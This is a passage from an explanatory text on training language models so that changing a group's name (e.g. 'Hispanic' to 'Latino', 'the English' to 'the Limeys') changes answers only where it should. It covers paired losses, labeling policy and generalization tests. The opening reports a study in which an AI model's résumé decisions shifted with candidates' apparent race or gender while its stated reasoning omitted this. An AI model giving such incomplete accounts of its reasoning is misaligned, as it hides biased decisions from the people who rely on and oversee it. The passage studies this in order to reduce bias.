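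Comparing a model's decisions is necessary because its stated reasons can leave out what influenced them. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

### Choosing what to pair and what to exempt

A selective version of the paired loss applies the penalty only to some questions:

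total loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ m(q, a, b) × |J(q, a) − J(q, b)|,

where m is 1 if the answer to question q should be the same under labels a and b, and 0 otherwise. The rule for setting m is the one for when a model owes the same answer, namely that both labels refer to the same people and the question is about those people. The table applies it to some earlier examples.

| Change of name | Question | Treatment in training |
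|---|---|---|
| "Hispanic" to "Latino" in a loan file | Can Luis repay the loan? | Penalize a difference |
| "The English" to "the Limeys" in a message | How reliable are English suppliers? | Penalize a difference |
| "The English" to "the Limeys" in a message | How hostile is the author? | Teach different answers |
| "Hispanic students" to "Latino students" in a scholarship's rules | Can a Brazilian apply? | Teach different answers |
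| "Hispanic" to "American of Mexican descent" | Does Daniel have an immigrant grandparent? | Leave out |

The training data has to include questions where the name should change the answer, with correct answers, because Garg and colleagues' classifier merged its identity words even where the penalty didn't apply. In the invented ratings for the warehouse message, the right hostility scores were 5 for "the English" and 40 for "the Limeys". A model that had merged the two names might answer 20 both times, which would be 15 points too high for the first and 20 too low for the second. The ordinary loss would then push it to tell the names apart again. Adding messages in which an English author uses "Limeys" would teach it that the word can be friendly.

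Evidence on whether this would work is mixed. Demir and colleagues' mixed training kept the differences that should remain, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't make their repair selective by changing the target answers. Gupta and colleagues also point to another experiment, in which half the hints were right and the model earned a reward for the correct answer whether the hint was right or wrong. That model still did well when the hint was right.

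Someone also has to decide which pairs belong in each category, and people will disagree. Demir and colleagues used a policy they had developed with experts. Labelers marked a pair as needing different answers only if they could name the specific content that should differ. They put unclear cases, which would include Daniel's, in a third category where either treatment was acceptable.

The pairs need checking for accidental differences too. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 9,450 prompts that were supposed to vary only in a person's race, gender and age. The researchers grouped prompts that differed in race, deleted the racial term and compared what was left. In 91% of the groups, the remaining text still differed. A model trained on such pairs would also learn to ignore some of those other differences,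 and a tester who used the pairs would overstate or understate the effect of race.

### Testing on names the model has not seen

None of these studies set out to train a model on two names for the same group, so nobody knows how far the effects of such training would spread. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) note that methods based on swapping terms depend heavily on the quality and completeness of the list of pairs. No list will contain every name, and new names keep appearing.

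A developer could train a model on "Hispanic" and "Latino" and on the two forms for autism, then test it on "Roma" and "Gypsies". Improvement on the test pair would suggest that the model had learned something general about names. In a second version, the developer could also train on "Roma", paired with another neutral name, and hold back only "Gypsies". If the model improved on "Gypsies" only in the second version, it would be applying what it learned to other names for the same group but not to other groups.

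Tests should also use dialects and languages that the training examples did not. A model trained on pairs in African American and standard English could be tested on Appalachian English or Bavarian. A model trained on English prompts could be tested on Hindi ones, with the names in both Latin letters and Devanagari, since a change of script alone can reorder a model's rankings. A test in French would probably be too easy, because training in English carries over better to languages that are common in the pretraining data.

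Tests should also vary the question format. Kondapally and colleagues' training was less reliable for comparisons than for single ratings, Gupta and colleagues' repairs had less effect when the hint was in a different part of the prompt, and one of Demir and colleagues' methods passed only the forced-choice tests. A thorough test would therefore place the name early and late in the prompt, ask about people alone and in pairs, and include open-ended questions.

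Suppose that training reduces the average label effect from 14 points to 4 for the names in the training pairs, but only from 9 to 8 for other names, with a noise floor of 4. The training has then corrected little beyond the names it used. If the effect falls to about 4 for both sets, the correction has generalized to other names, but the developer still needs to check the hostility ratings. If the model now gives the same 5 points to the writer of "The Limeys have opened a warehouse" and the writer of "The English have opened a warehouse", it no longer distinguishes the insult from the neutral name.
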